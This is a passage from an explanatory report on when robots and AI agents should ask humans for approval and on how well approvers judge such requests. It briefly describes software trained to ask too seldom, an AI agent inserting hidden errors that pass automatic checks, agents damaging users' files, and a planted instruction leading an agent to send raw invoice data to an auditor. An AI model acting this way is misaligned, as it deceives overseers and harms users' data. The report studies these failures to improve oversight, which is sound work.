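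| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0, which averages 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and waits only with new-style code, because the person can then infer from the waiting that the code is new-style. So even when the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goals, the best policy sometimes has the assistant act without asking.

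When one party knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone without loss. When each knows something the other does not, giving the person more information can mean that the assistant should wait for approval less often. Garber and colleagues give a variant in which the assistant should always wait if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but should run one kind of code unasked if the person sees the whole number. Letting the assistant send more messages can also reduce how often it waits. If the person ignores what a request implies, giving them more information can lower the joint score.

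These results assume a single decision and no penalty for taking up the person's attention. Even so, they are a reason not to let task software work out when to ask for approval. In the file example, the higher average includes a case that scores −1, which nobody had the chance to refuse. Losing a point over undeleted files is tolerable, but a warehouse that uses the same principle to gain speed may be accepting an occasional injury. The designer should therefore decide which movements always need approval and exclude that list from what the software optimises.

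### From confidence thresholds to conformal prediction

Most real task software has no model of the operator. Like the software in the parcel cell, it requests approval when its confidence falls below a threshold. An overconfident model can report a confidence of 0.9 and be wrong far more often than one time in ten, so an engineer who sets the threshold at 0.9 cannot tell from that number alone how many errors will get through.

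Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from the software's past errors, so that it meets a success rate chosen in advance. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Their system, KnowNo, used a language model to plan each step. Applied to the two grey bags, with a target of 85%, the procedure would run as follows:

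1. Collect 400 past cases typical of the job, and have a person label the correct option in each.
2. For each case, record the model's confidence in the correct option and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the model gave the right answer little credit.
3. Put the 400 results in order and take number 341, which is 85% of 401, rounded up. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. In a new case, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
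5. If one option is left, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

If the model gives the upper bag 0.55 and the lower bag 0.35, both remain candidates and the robot asks which one to pick. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.08, the robot picks the upper bag.

The guarantee comes from ranking the results. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 401 places in the order. The chance that it lands at or below place 341 is therefore at least 341 ÷ 401, or 85%, and whenever it does, the correct option is among those kept. This holds even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate, though a poor model keeps more options, so the robot asks for help more often.

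KnowNo also handled tasks with several steps, where one choice affects the next. It scored each sequence by the lowest confidence the model gave the correct option at any step, and set the threshold on whole sequences instead of single steps.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the software had been told only some of them. With a target of 75%, the arm completed the task in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, a mobile robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can carry out the plan, that the software has an accurate list of the objects present, and that the person answers correctly.

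The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of its tasks, which is reasonable when the person knows which bowl they meant and the robot doesn't. But requests that frequent would be nearly useless as a danger signal. If the robot asked about every hazardous action and 67% of the safe ones, a request would multiply the odds of a hazard by only 1.5. An operator who started from odds of one in 1,000 would raise them to about 1.5 in 1,000, and would rightly carry on. In the bracket case, unlike in KnowNo, the robot has the information the person needs, so its request should include it.

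### Later systems that ask less often

More recent work tries to reduce the number of requests while keeping the guarantee. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to account for conformal prediction, so that fewer options pass the threshold and the robot asks less often.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses a gap in KnowNo, which assumed that the robot could carry out any plan it chose. One model generates ten possible movements for the robot, a second predicts what each would do, and a third describes the predicted results in words. A fourth selects the description that best fits the instruction, always with "none of the above" as an option. If a single movement passes the conformal threshold, the robot carries it out. If several choices pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over the controls.

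Without calibration, the selecting model was overconfident and often chose a faulty movement instead of rejecting all the options. With calibration, the system met its 85% target in simulation and on a real arm. When the arm was placing cups, people had to take over for about 6% of the steps. This compares with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% with a method that called for help when several copies of the model disagreed. In the harder task of inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order. A spoken clarification counted as only one step of human effort, which favours a system that asks questions.

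The "none of the above" option comes closer to handling the shelf example, because the robot can report that every movement it has generated would go wrong. But the guarantee holds only if the descriptions match what would happen. The predicting model was trained on 350 runs each for the cup and block tasks. A model trained without examples of a collapsing shelf would probably predict an ordinary pick, leaving the selecting model no basis for rejecting the movement.

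The calibration also assumes that cases are interchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, points out that this is less plausible when a robot's earlier actions affect what it meets later. Sequence-level thresholds deal with part of this problem, but they do not account for changes made after the calibration, such as new packaging or racks in a warehouse.

### A success rate is not a hazard rate

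An 85% guarantee allows the software to be wrong in up to 15% of cases, no matter which ones. If one action in 1,000 is hazardous, the software could miss every hazard and still be right 99.9% of the time. Raising the target to 99% would not change this, because the guarantee is an average over all cases and rare hazards hardly affect it.

To limit missed hazards, an engineer has to collect examples of hazards and calibrate on them. A limit on false alarms can be calibrated on safe runs, which are easy to collect. Under the ranking rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% takes at least 499 safe runs, because with fewer the threshold's rank would fall beyond the end of the list. Ren and colleagues used a stricter standard, 99% confidence that the threshold from a particular set of runs will keep to the limit, which takes about 2,300 runs. A picking cell can complete that many in an ordinary morning,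 but a robot whose runs take ten minutes each would need much longer.

### Detectors for failing runs

Several recent systems, calibrated on successful runs in this way, raise an alarm while the robot is working if a failure looks likely. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures. A model of the robot's surroundings predicts what the next movements will lead to, and the detector turns these predictions into a failure score. The alarm threshold changes during the run because some stages look riskier than others even when all goes well. *FailureSpot* (2026) also sets a changing threshold from successful runs, and tries to identify when the failure begins.

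Zhang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. It was 94% on a set of short simulated tasks, 80% on longer ones and 78% on household tasks averaging more than 8,500 steps. They tried several false-alarm limits and kept the one that gave the best balanced accuracy. That limit was 2% of successful runs for the first two sets and 20% for the third.

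Those limits are ten and a hundred times the 0.2% that the warehouse operator needs, although they apply to whole runs and hers applies to single actions. One of the longer tasks has twelve pick-and-place actions, so 2% per run would be about 0.17% per action, close to her limit. But a detector with 80% balanced accuracy and no more than 2% false alarms catches at most 62% of failures, and that many misses lower her limit to about 0.12%. Balanced accuracy is also the wrong measure to maximise here, because it gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, however rare failures are.

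*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a failure detector that needs no recorded failures. One part measures how far the model's internal state has strayed from its states on the training data. The other compares successive plans. A vision-language-action model usually replans before it has carried out its whole plan, so consecutive plans overlap, and if the overlapping parts keep differing, the robot is probably in trouble. Results varied widely across six real tasks and two robot models. The detector's score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught, was a perfect 1.00 for one model on a kitchen task and 0.63 for the other on a task with cups.

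General vision-language models can also judge whether a robot has failed. *Guardian* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was right about 77% to 80% of the time on three sets of real robot recordings, while several models built for robots did worse. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. If a model were right 80% of the time on both good and bad runs, an alarm would multiply the odds of a hazard by four, for example from one in 1,000 to about four in 1,000.

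All these detectors look for task failure, which is only loosely related to danger. A robot can fail harmlessly by closing its gripper on air, or succeed in fetching the right box but hit a passing worker on the way. An unfamiliar internal state might result from a bent bracket or a new brand of tape, and Seligmann and colleagues note that an unfamiliar situation need not lead to failure. The operator learns from such an alarm only that something is unusual, which is worth a look but is much weaker evidence than she gets from Tong's robot.

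Software updates can also undo the calibration. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on one robot model and tested it on another, it sometimes worked well and sometimes did little better than chance. A site that installs a new model should therefore not assume that the previous false-alarm rate still applies.

### How ready current robot models are

Kube and colleagues emphasise detection and reporting in their industrial criteria for robot models. They want models to recognise unfamiliar situations during operation, report how confident they are, and fall back on a safe behaviour. Confidence should be reported separately for factors such as perception and the safety margin, so that a system can halt, ask for clarification or call a supervisor as its reliability drops. They also call for checks independent of the model controlling the robot.

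Researchers have already built most of these parts. Kube and colleagues cite work on predicting anomalies, calibrating confidence, asking for help and detecting failures. They conclude that the main problem is that nobody has combined these methods into one system that a factory could inspect and audit. A robot that detects anomalies well may have no way to alert the supervisor, and one that asks well-calibrated questions about its instructions may be unable to detect damaged shelves.

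The low scores for current models are probably a little too harsh. A criterion was counted as unmet unless the published paper clearly supported it, so a company that had built a warning system without describing it got no credit. But an employer choosing a robot also can't rely on a warning system that the maker hasn't documented.

The survey also describes attacks in which altered images or text badly degraded vision-language-action models and, in some cases, let researchers take control of them. A model can hardly be trusted to report the danger while someone is manipulating its input, which is another reason for independent checks.

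### When the operator has to learn what a request means

The operator in Tong's example can act on a request only if she knows when the robot sends one. Tong considers how the operator might learn this over repeated retrievals.

The approver might learn of the danger from accidents. The number of retrievals she needs is roughly the distance between her current estimate and her threshold, divided by the average evidence from each outcome, with both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). In the shelf example, one retrieval is always enough, because a toppled stack or a dropped item proves that the shelf is damaged. Even a normal pick with some instability is twice as likely if the shelf is damaged, and raises her estimate from 30% to 46%, past her threshold of 34%. But that retrieval has an expected loss of 840 points, and someone may be standing in the aisle.

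The robot could also ask even though it expects her to approve. If it asks only about real hazards and she realizes this afterwards, the first request fails but later ones succeed. Tong finds that this policy is better than never asking if the probability that the operator is cautious is above 0.12 divided by a discount factor, which measures how much the team values the next round compared with this one. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13. Tong leaves open how the policy compares with learning from accidents, and what the best policy over many rounds would be.

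Both routes rely on the hazard staying the same from one round to the next. In a warehouse, the next retrieval is usually from another shelf, so knowing that this bracket was bent is of little use. The robot's record of how many past requests were about real hazards is still useful there, but the operator can learn it from experience only if someone inspects the shelf after each request and tells her the result. Otherwise, a hazard she stops looks the same as a false alarm, because nothing falls in either case. The employer could also tell her the protocol and the measured false-alarm rate in training, which costs less than letting her learn from toppled stacks.

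Even an operator who knows the protocol may misread the screen or answer out of habit. Tong's operator never does.

### Hazards the software misses, and people outside the game

In the game, the robot always recognises a damaged shelf. If it recognised only half of them, it would retrieve items from the other half without asking for approval. With Tong's 30% hazard rate, about 18% of the retrievals it made without asking would be from damaged shelves. An operator who had learned to take requests seriously might also have learned to assume that a retrieval is safe when the robot doesn't ask, which would be a bad mistake at that rate.

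A better detector reduces this risk, but protecting against the bent brackets it still misses requires measures that don't depend on the task software. Regular rack inspections would find some of them. The safety control system could also limit the arm's speed at height, or stop the robot when a scanner detects a person nearby, whether or not anyone knows about the bracket.

The assumption that the robot and operator share goals is the hardest to defend. Tong's robot and operator receive the same score, which includes everything the operator cares about. Real task software is trained to maximize whatever its developers rewarded. If they measured picks per hour and counted each request as lost time, they may have trained it to ask too seldom. Most of the studies above count fewer requests as an improvement, so this software would score well in them. A buyer should therefore ask how many real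 hazards the software reported, as well as how rarely it interrupted.

The game assigns no payoff to the worker walking down the aisle. The −1,000 for a toppled stack is the operator's own valuation, and she also receives the +500 when the fast pick goes well. The worker gets no share of the time saved but would suffer most of the harm if the stack fell. If the operator undervalues that harm, she and the robot can both play the game perfectly and still injure someone.

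The worker in the aisle has the most use for the robot's information. An approval request goes to the operator, and the worker keeps walking while the operator reads it, judges it and answers. As soon as the robot detects a bent bracket, it could hold its arm still and warn the worker directly with a flashing light and a sound in the aisle. A false alarm would only make the worker take another aisle.

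## What approvers are shown and how well they judge it

The operator in Tong's game never misreads a request, but a real approver often looks at a screen for only a few seconds and may misread it, believe it too readily or stop reading it. A better screen can give approvers information they lack, but it may not improve their decisions. To find out whether it does, researchers have to show people dangerous proposals and count how many they refuse. Few have done this with robots, so much of the evidence comes from software, medicine and teaching.

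### What each kind of display supplies

Suppose the arm in the parcel cell has stopped halfway to the conveyor with a parcel in its gripper. The task software asks the remote supervisor to approve a return to the home position. The request could contain any of these:

| On the screen | Missing information it supplies | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bare confirm button | Only that the robot is waiting | The approver assumes that something else has already checked for danger |
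| Fault code, such as "vacuum low" | What the controls detected | The code gives a symptom, and the cause could be a torn suction cup, a wet box or a bad sensor |
| Camera view | The load, and people within view | The picture looks complete but covers part of the cell and is seconds old |
| Preview of the planned path | The next motion | The path looks clear because an obstacle is missing from the software's map |
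| Stated reason | Why the software proposes the action, perhaps including a hazard | A fluent reason makes a wrong proposal more convincing |
| Confidence figure | The software's estimate of success | The model may be overconfident, and success at the task is not the same as safety |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents that work on people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. An approver who sees only "return home" has the same problem with a robot, because the command's effect depends on where the arm is, what it is holding and what is in its way.

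A path preview is more informative, but a learned model may replan midway, and then the arm won't follow the path on the screen. The controls would have to hold the arm to the approved path or send a new request when the plan changes. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to software agents. Their system ties each approval to the exact action the person reviewed and checks again if the details change. It also takes its facts from a separate record of events, never from the agent's own account. For a robot, that would mean displaying the sensor readings next to anything the model writes about them.

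Mavridou and colleagues distinguish status data, which makes a person aware of the robot's state, from decision support, which is meant to influence what the person does. A camera view is status data, while a recommendation with a reason is decision support. Decision support can save the approver a lot of work, but it can also replace the approver's own judgement.

### What European law requires the screen to convey

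The European Union's Machinery Regulation (Annex III, section 1.2.2) requires that if one control can perform several actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to perform and, where necessary, have the operator confirm it. This would apply to a green button at the remote desk that accepts a grasp in one request and sends the arm home in the next. A supervisor who has pressed it two hundred times for grasps could easily press it again without noticing that the action has changed.

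A label reading "return home" would meet that requirement, since section 1.2.2 covers the action but not its consequences. Section 1.1.6 also requires machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that works with varying levels of autonomy to communicate its planned actions to operators, where relevant, in a way they can understand. The European Union gives "what it is going to do and why" as examples.

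This duty has gaps. It covers operators, but not a worker walking down the aisle. "Self-evolving" is not among the 38 terms the Regulation defines, and a maker could argue that a model no longer evolves once its training ends and its settings are fixed. The maker also decides how to explain the "why". "Low confidence in grasp" gives a reason of sorts, but it would not have warned anybody about the bent bracket.

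The explanation has to be comprehensible, which a maker can test by checking whether operators act correctly on it.

### Spotting a collision before the arm moves

One of the few experiments to measure this directly is from 2017. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 novices to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 motions in three ways:

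- They watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.
- They looked at a computer model of the planned path on a monitor, and could turn the view with a mouse and keyboard.
- They wore a headset that drew the planned path over the real table, and could walk around it.

Participants correctly judged 60% of the 14 motions when watching the arm, 66% with the monitor and 76% with the headset. Judging a motion took 19 seconds on average with the monitor and 12 with the headset.

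The monitor's advantage over watching the moving arm was small enough to be due to chance. That is discouraging for remote approval, because a supervisor in another city would be using a monitor. The headset worked better for people who were standing beside the robot and could see the real blocks. They could also have spotted a block that was missing from the robot's map. Everyone watched the moving arm first, so practice may explain part of the improvement with either preview.

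Even with the headset, people misjudged about one path in four, although nothing on the table was moving. A program can check a planned path against every mapped object far more reliably. It makes more sense to ask the approver about things the program has no data on, such as a ladder somebody left in the cell an hour ago.

*ROS2MR* (2026), which describes a system for displaying planned robot paths in a headset, still cites the 2017 result as evidence that such displays help people identify collisions. Several newer studies don't measure whether people identify collisions. *XR-DT* (2025), for example, tested a headset display of a mobile robot's planned path and collected 53 usable questionnaires. Average trust rose from 2.20 to 4.75 out of 5, and the safety rating from 2.87 to 3.54. Those ratings don't show whether anyone would have refused a dangerous path. If the display raises trust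 in bad plans as much as in good ones, it makes the approver worse at rejecting the bad ones.

People can also accept recommendations that they trust less. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

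*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) uses augmented reality to correct people's mistaken ideas of what a robot can see. An approver who knows the limits of the robot's field of view should be less likely to assume that it has detected a colleague behind it.

Drawing more on the screen can also hide things. In a pilot for *ReachVox* (2025), six people tried a preview made of many see-through copies of the arm along its path. It helped them judge where they could stand safely, but it cluttered the view so much that the researchers left it out of the main study. Rosen and colleagues' headset drew the virtual arm in front of real objects even where the arm would pass behind them. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review, advises that overlays should never obscure the physical robot or hazard. This matters most for a technician inside the cell, who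 could be hit by the part of the arm that the overlay hides.

### Accepting a wrong proposal

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal despite available evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, where crews acted on incorrect advice from automated systems and missed problems that the systems did not flag.

Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with mammograms gives an idea of how strong it can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Radiologists' ratings were correct this often:

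| Experience | Correct suggestion or none of the 12 errors | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestions were wrong.

A picking robot that has been right for weeks builds credibility, as those first ten mammograms did. But rating a mammogram takes fine judgement, whereas a person standing next to a robot arm is usually easy to spot if the image shows them. The suggestions were also simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate for a working product. The experiment is good evidence that experience doesn't remove the bias, but weaker evidence about how many hazards a robot supervisor would miss.

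Explanations can make the problem worse. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared several kinds of AI help for judging tutoring sessions. Written reasoning significantly increased people's acceptance of wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. The robot equivalent of highlighting would be a circle around the bracket in the camera picture, which shows the approver where the evidence is without adding an argument for a conclusion. The study did not involve physical hazards, so a robot maker would need to test whether its findings apply to them.

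The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. On many approval screens, accepting takes one click, while refusing means filling in a form or telephoning the site. Refusing should also take one click, and the approver can fill in the form once the arm is safely parked.

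*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the others used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by working fast. A remote supervisor is trained and doing a real job, like the experts, but has a reason to rush, like the online workers, with 240 requests an hour to answer.

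One remedy is to have people decide before they see the proposal. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Plus One Robotics' supervisors already work this way when they mark a parcel. Automation bias would become more of a risk if they only checked outlines proposed by software. For hazardous movements, the screen could display the planned path only after the approver has marked every person in the picture.

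### Novices, experts and confidence

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied how people with different amounts of experience supervise a robot. Their 27 participants (11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics or AI, and 5 experienced operators) watched the same four recorded runs of a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. In each run, the robot eventually got stuck or made a poor choice. Participants could step in once per run by marking a point for the robot to drive to, and the researchers then simulated what it would have done next.

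Novices stepped in earliest, usually in response to an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover by itself, and the points they marked led it away from trouble. Novices' help produced no statistically detectable increase in how much of the tunnel the robot explored, compared with the robot working alone. In one of the four runs, the robot did better without human help.

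Novices were as confident as experts, rating their confidence at 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while the middle group rated theirs at only 4.2. An employer therefore can't identify good supervisors by asking how sure they are. But these figures come from 19 people, and five experts are too few to say much about experts generally. The analysis also seems to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences between groups are less certain than they appear.

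The robot was exploring a tunnel with nobody in it, so stepping in early wasted time. In a warehouse, an early stop might prevent an injury. The novices' caution could be an advantage there, but not their poor choice of where to send the robot. This suggests letting a new supervisor stop any robot but leaving unusual movements to someone more experienced. Most participants, especially the novices, also preferred the robot to ask for help. Section 1.1.6 of the Machinery Regulation requires makers to adapt the interface to the foreseeable characteristics of operators, which would include how much they know about the robot.

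In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a hidden error. The code still passed the automatic checks, and participants knew those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

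Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of robots, a supervisor who knows parcels, grippers and conveyors will catch more errors than one who has only spent a long time approving requests.

### Attention over a long watch

People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Mackworth demonstrated this with a simulated radar display in the founding study of the subject. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* recounts that observers' detection of infrequent signals fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. The decline can come sooner in real jobs. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites research in which highly trained lifeguards missed significantly more within 10 minutes of continuous watching.

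*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, reports that vigilance also declines in drivers of automated cars and people watching surveillance screens, though some psychologists attribute the decline to dull laboratory tasks. Answering requests all day is a different task, since each request calls for a response. The decline applies more to the supervisor's other job of watching a live view for a torn belt or a person in the background, where hours may pass with nothing to report.

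Better automation can add to the difficulty. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took over more of a task, people had a lower workload and did better at routine work, but were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. A robot that needs help twice a day may therefore get worse help than one that needs it every few minutes.

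Where people look also depends on what the robots are doing. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people with no experience of the task as each watched recordings of two home robots for eight minutes, with three camera views per robot. People shifted their gaze from one robot to the other for fine gripper movements more often than the share of time spent on those movements would predict. They did so less often than predicted for driving and standing idle.

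This pattern is a concern in a warehouse, where a mobile robot is more likely to injure someone by driving into them than by picking up a bottle. An alert or a coloured border could draw the supervisor's eye to a robot that is about to drive through an occupied aisle. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone noticed a hazard, and participants had to talk to the robots throughout, which may have affected where they looked. The study gives designers a reason to check where supervisors look, but it is not enough to predict where they will look.

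### Approving out of habit

Habitual approval occurs when a person has accepted so many similar requests that they press the button without making a decision. It differs from automation bias in that the approver may not have read the proposal.

The largest recent measurement is from software. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, in 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%.

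The code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure its quality, but they point out that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, and that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Habit is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, though reviewers might also comment less because they have learned where an agent goes wrong.

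In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Others had stopped answering prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports about file damage and other trouble with AI agents, the user had switched on a mode that approved everything automatically.

Robot approvals are probably at least as prone to habit as code approvals, because mistakes rarely have consequences that would break the habit. A supervisor who accepts a poor grasp usually sees the arm drop a parcel and try again, whereas a programmer who approves bad code may hear about it later from an angry colleague.

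Removing needless requests is more promising than adding an "Are you sure?" box, which would not help for long because people can learn to click twice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its programming agent sent 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. A fenced cell with enforced speed and position limits is a kind of sandbox for a robot arm. Inside it, the software can choose among ordinary parcels without asking permission, and request approval only for movements that could hurt someone. Both kinds of sandbox depend on someone having set the limits correctly.

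### The objection that fuller screens add load

A supervisor with 240 requests an hour has about 15 seconds for each, so an employer might reasonably object to anything that takes longer to read. An experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives this objection some support. They had 80 unpaid volunteers approve or refuse actions proposed by a software agent. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

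In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions refused | Median time | Workload (out of 100) |
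|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| Exact action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full history | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds | 44 |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds | 43 |

At best, the screens with the most information cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but they doubled the time approvers took and raised their workload by more than half. If each request at the remote desk took 33 seconds, the requests from one hour would take more than two hours to answer.

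But the last two screens contained the same facts. Stating the consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") saved about five seconds compared with listing every event in order, and did not add to the workload. People also approved fewer unsafe actions when the screen stated the consequence, although the difference of about eight percentage points could be due to chance. Similarly, in the robot experiment, people judged paths faster with the headset than with the monitor and found it less taxing. Much of the workload seems to come from assembling the information, which a designer can do beforehand.

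An approver might receive a request for a robot to move a pallet into lane 4. The robot, the pallet and the lane are all permitted, but an hour earlier a technician switched off the lane's scanner for repair. A log would list that event among dozens of others. A better screen would display the warning "The scanner in lane 4 is off. The robot will not detect people there."

The employer can also show the fuller screen only for hazardous requests. At 33 seconds each, twelve of these an hour would take less than seven minutes. The other requests, about which bag to pick, can stay as short as they are now.

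A stated consequence can only include what the system has detected. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind Hossain and colleagues' screen detected 89% of 120 violations. An approver who gets used to reading one clear sentence may stop looking for violations the software missed.

### A test with inserted hazards

An employer can measure how well its own approvers do by inserting simulated hazardous requests among the real ones. Hossain and colleagues' study provides a model, but half of its requests were unsafe and everyone was looking for trouble. A test during normal work would be closer to the real job. For the remote desk, it could run as follows:

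1. Site staff and the integrator list hazards that could plausibly occur, such as a person leaning on the fence beside the planned path or a leaking drum in the container.
2. They stage each hazard with the robot switched off and take pictures with the cell's own cameras. They also take a matching picture without the hazard, so that approvers can't recognise a test by its style.
3. The system sends these pictures as ordinary requests at unpredictable times, including late in the shift. It blocks the answers from reaching any robot.
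4. It records whether the approver accepted or refused and how long they took.
5. After each answer, or at the end of the shift, the approver learns which requests were tests.

The employer should tell staff beforehand that tests will happen, and should intercept any call about a test before it reaches the warehouse floor. Otherwise people there may start treating real warnings as drills. Punishing individual misses would also spoil the results, because an approver's safest course would then be to refuse anything unusual.

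An evaluation of approvers needs to measure the share of hazards they catch, the share of safe requests they refuse, and how long they take to decide. An approver who refuses every request catches every hazard but also blocks all the safe work. One who takes two minutes over each request may be accurate but could not keep up with the queue.

Suppose five supervisors each receive one hazardous and one matching safe request per shift for 20 shifts. They catch 80 of the 100 hazards and refuse 5 of the 100 safe requests. The catch rate is 80%, but the margin of error depends heavily on the number of cases:

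| Hazards inserted | Hazards caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Twenty cases are therefore far too few to rank one supervisor against another. A supervisor who misses 14% of hazards in the long run would still get a perfect score on twenty cases about 5% of the time.

The range for 100 cases is also too narrow if the supervisors differ. Suppose the five supervisors each faced 20 hazards and caught 20, 19, 17, 14 and 10 of them. The average is still 80%, but on some shifts the supervisor catches only half. If the employer wants to predict how future supervisors will do on average, the range is about 55% to 100%, because five people are a small sample.

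Comparing two screens takes even more cases. If supervisors caught 16 of 20 hazards with a new screen and 12 of 20 with the old one, the difference could easily be due to chance. The employer would need about 80 hazards per screen for a good chance of detecting a real improvement from 60% to 80%. Several sites with the same equipment could pool their results.

The individual misses are often more useful than the percentage. Suppose 12 of the 20 missed hazards were at the edge of the picture or too small to make out on a phone. Another camera might help with those, but more training would do little. If supervisors took nine seconds over the hazards they caught and four over the ones they missed, the pace of the queue is a more likely cause. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't.

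The test probably overstates how well approvers judge hazards, because hazards are more common in it than in real work. In the programming experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The samples are small, but the result suggests that alertness fades quickly. A supervisor who meets a staged hazard every shift is likely to be more watchful than one who hasn't seen a real one for a year, so an employer should treat the measured 80% as the most it can expect.

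## Stopping and overriding a moving robot

An approver who has accepted a dangerous movement may still be able to stop it. A suspicion of danger is enough reason to do so, even if they don't know where everyone is or what the robot will do next, because a needless stop usually only interrupts production. At 25 picks a minute, a two-minute stop in the parcel cell loses 50 picks, whereas a wrong start can kill someone. Anyone nearby should therefore be able to stop the robot, including people who are not allowed to start it.

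### When stopping adds danger

A suction gripper may drop a heavy box if the stop also cuts off the vacuum. An arm that has pinned someone against a frame can keep pressing after it stops. If a robot is turning a plastic part in front of a heater and the stop halts the arm but leaves the heater on, the part may catch fire.

Nobody has time to think this through when pressing the emergency stop, so the designer has to do it beforehand. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation (Annex III, section 1.2.4.3), an emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger or permit protective movements, such as opening a clamp. In the heater example, the button should also switch off the heater. For the heavy box, the designer could choose a gripper that keeps its hold without power.

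A stop button cannot prevent every accident. OSHA warns that a leaking hydraulic line can lose pressure and let an arm drop on a worker. The Regulation does not require an emergency stop on a machine where one would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

### Normal, protective and emergency stops

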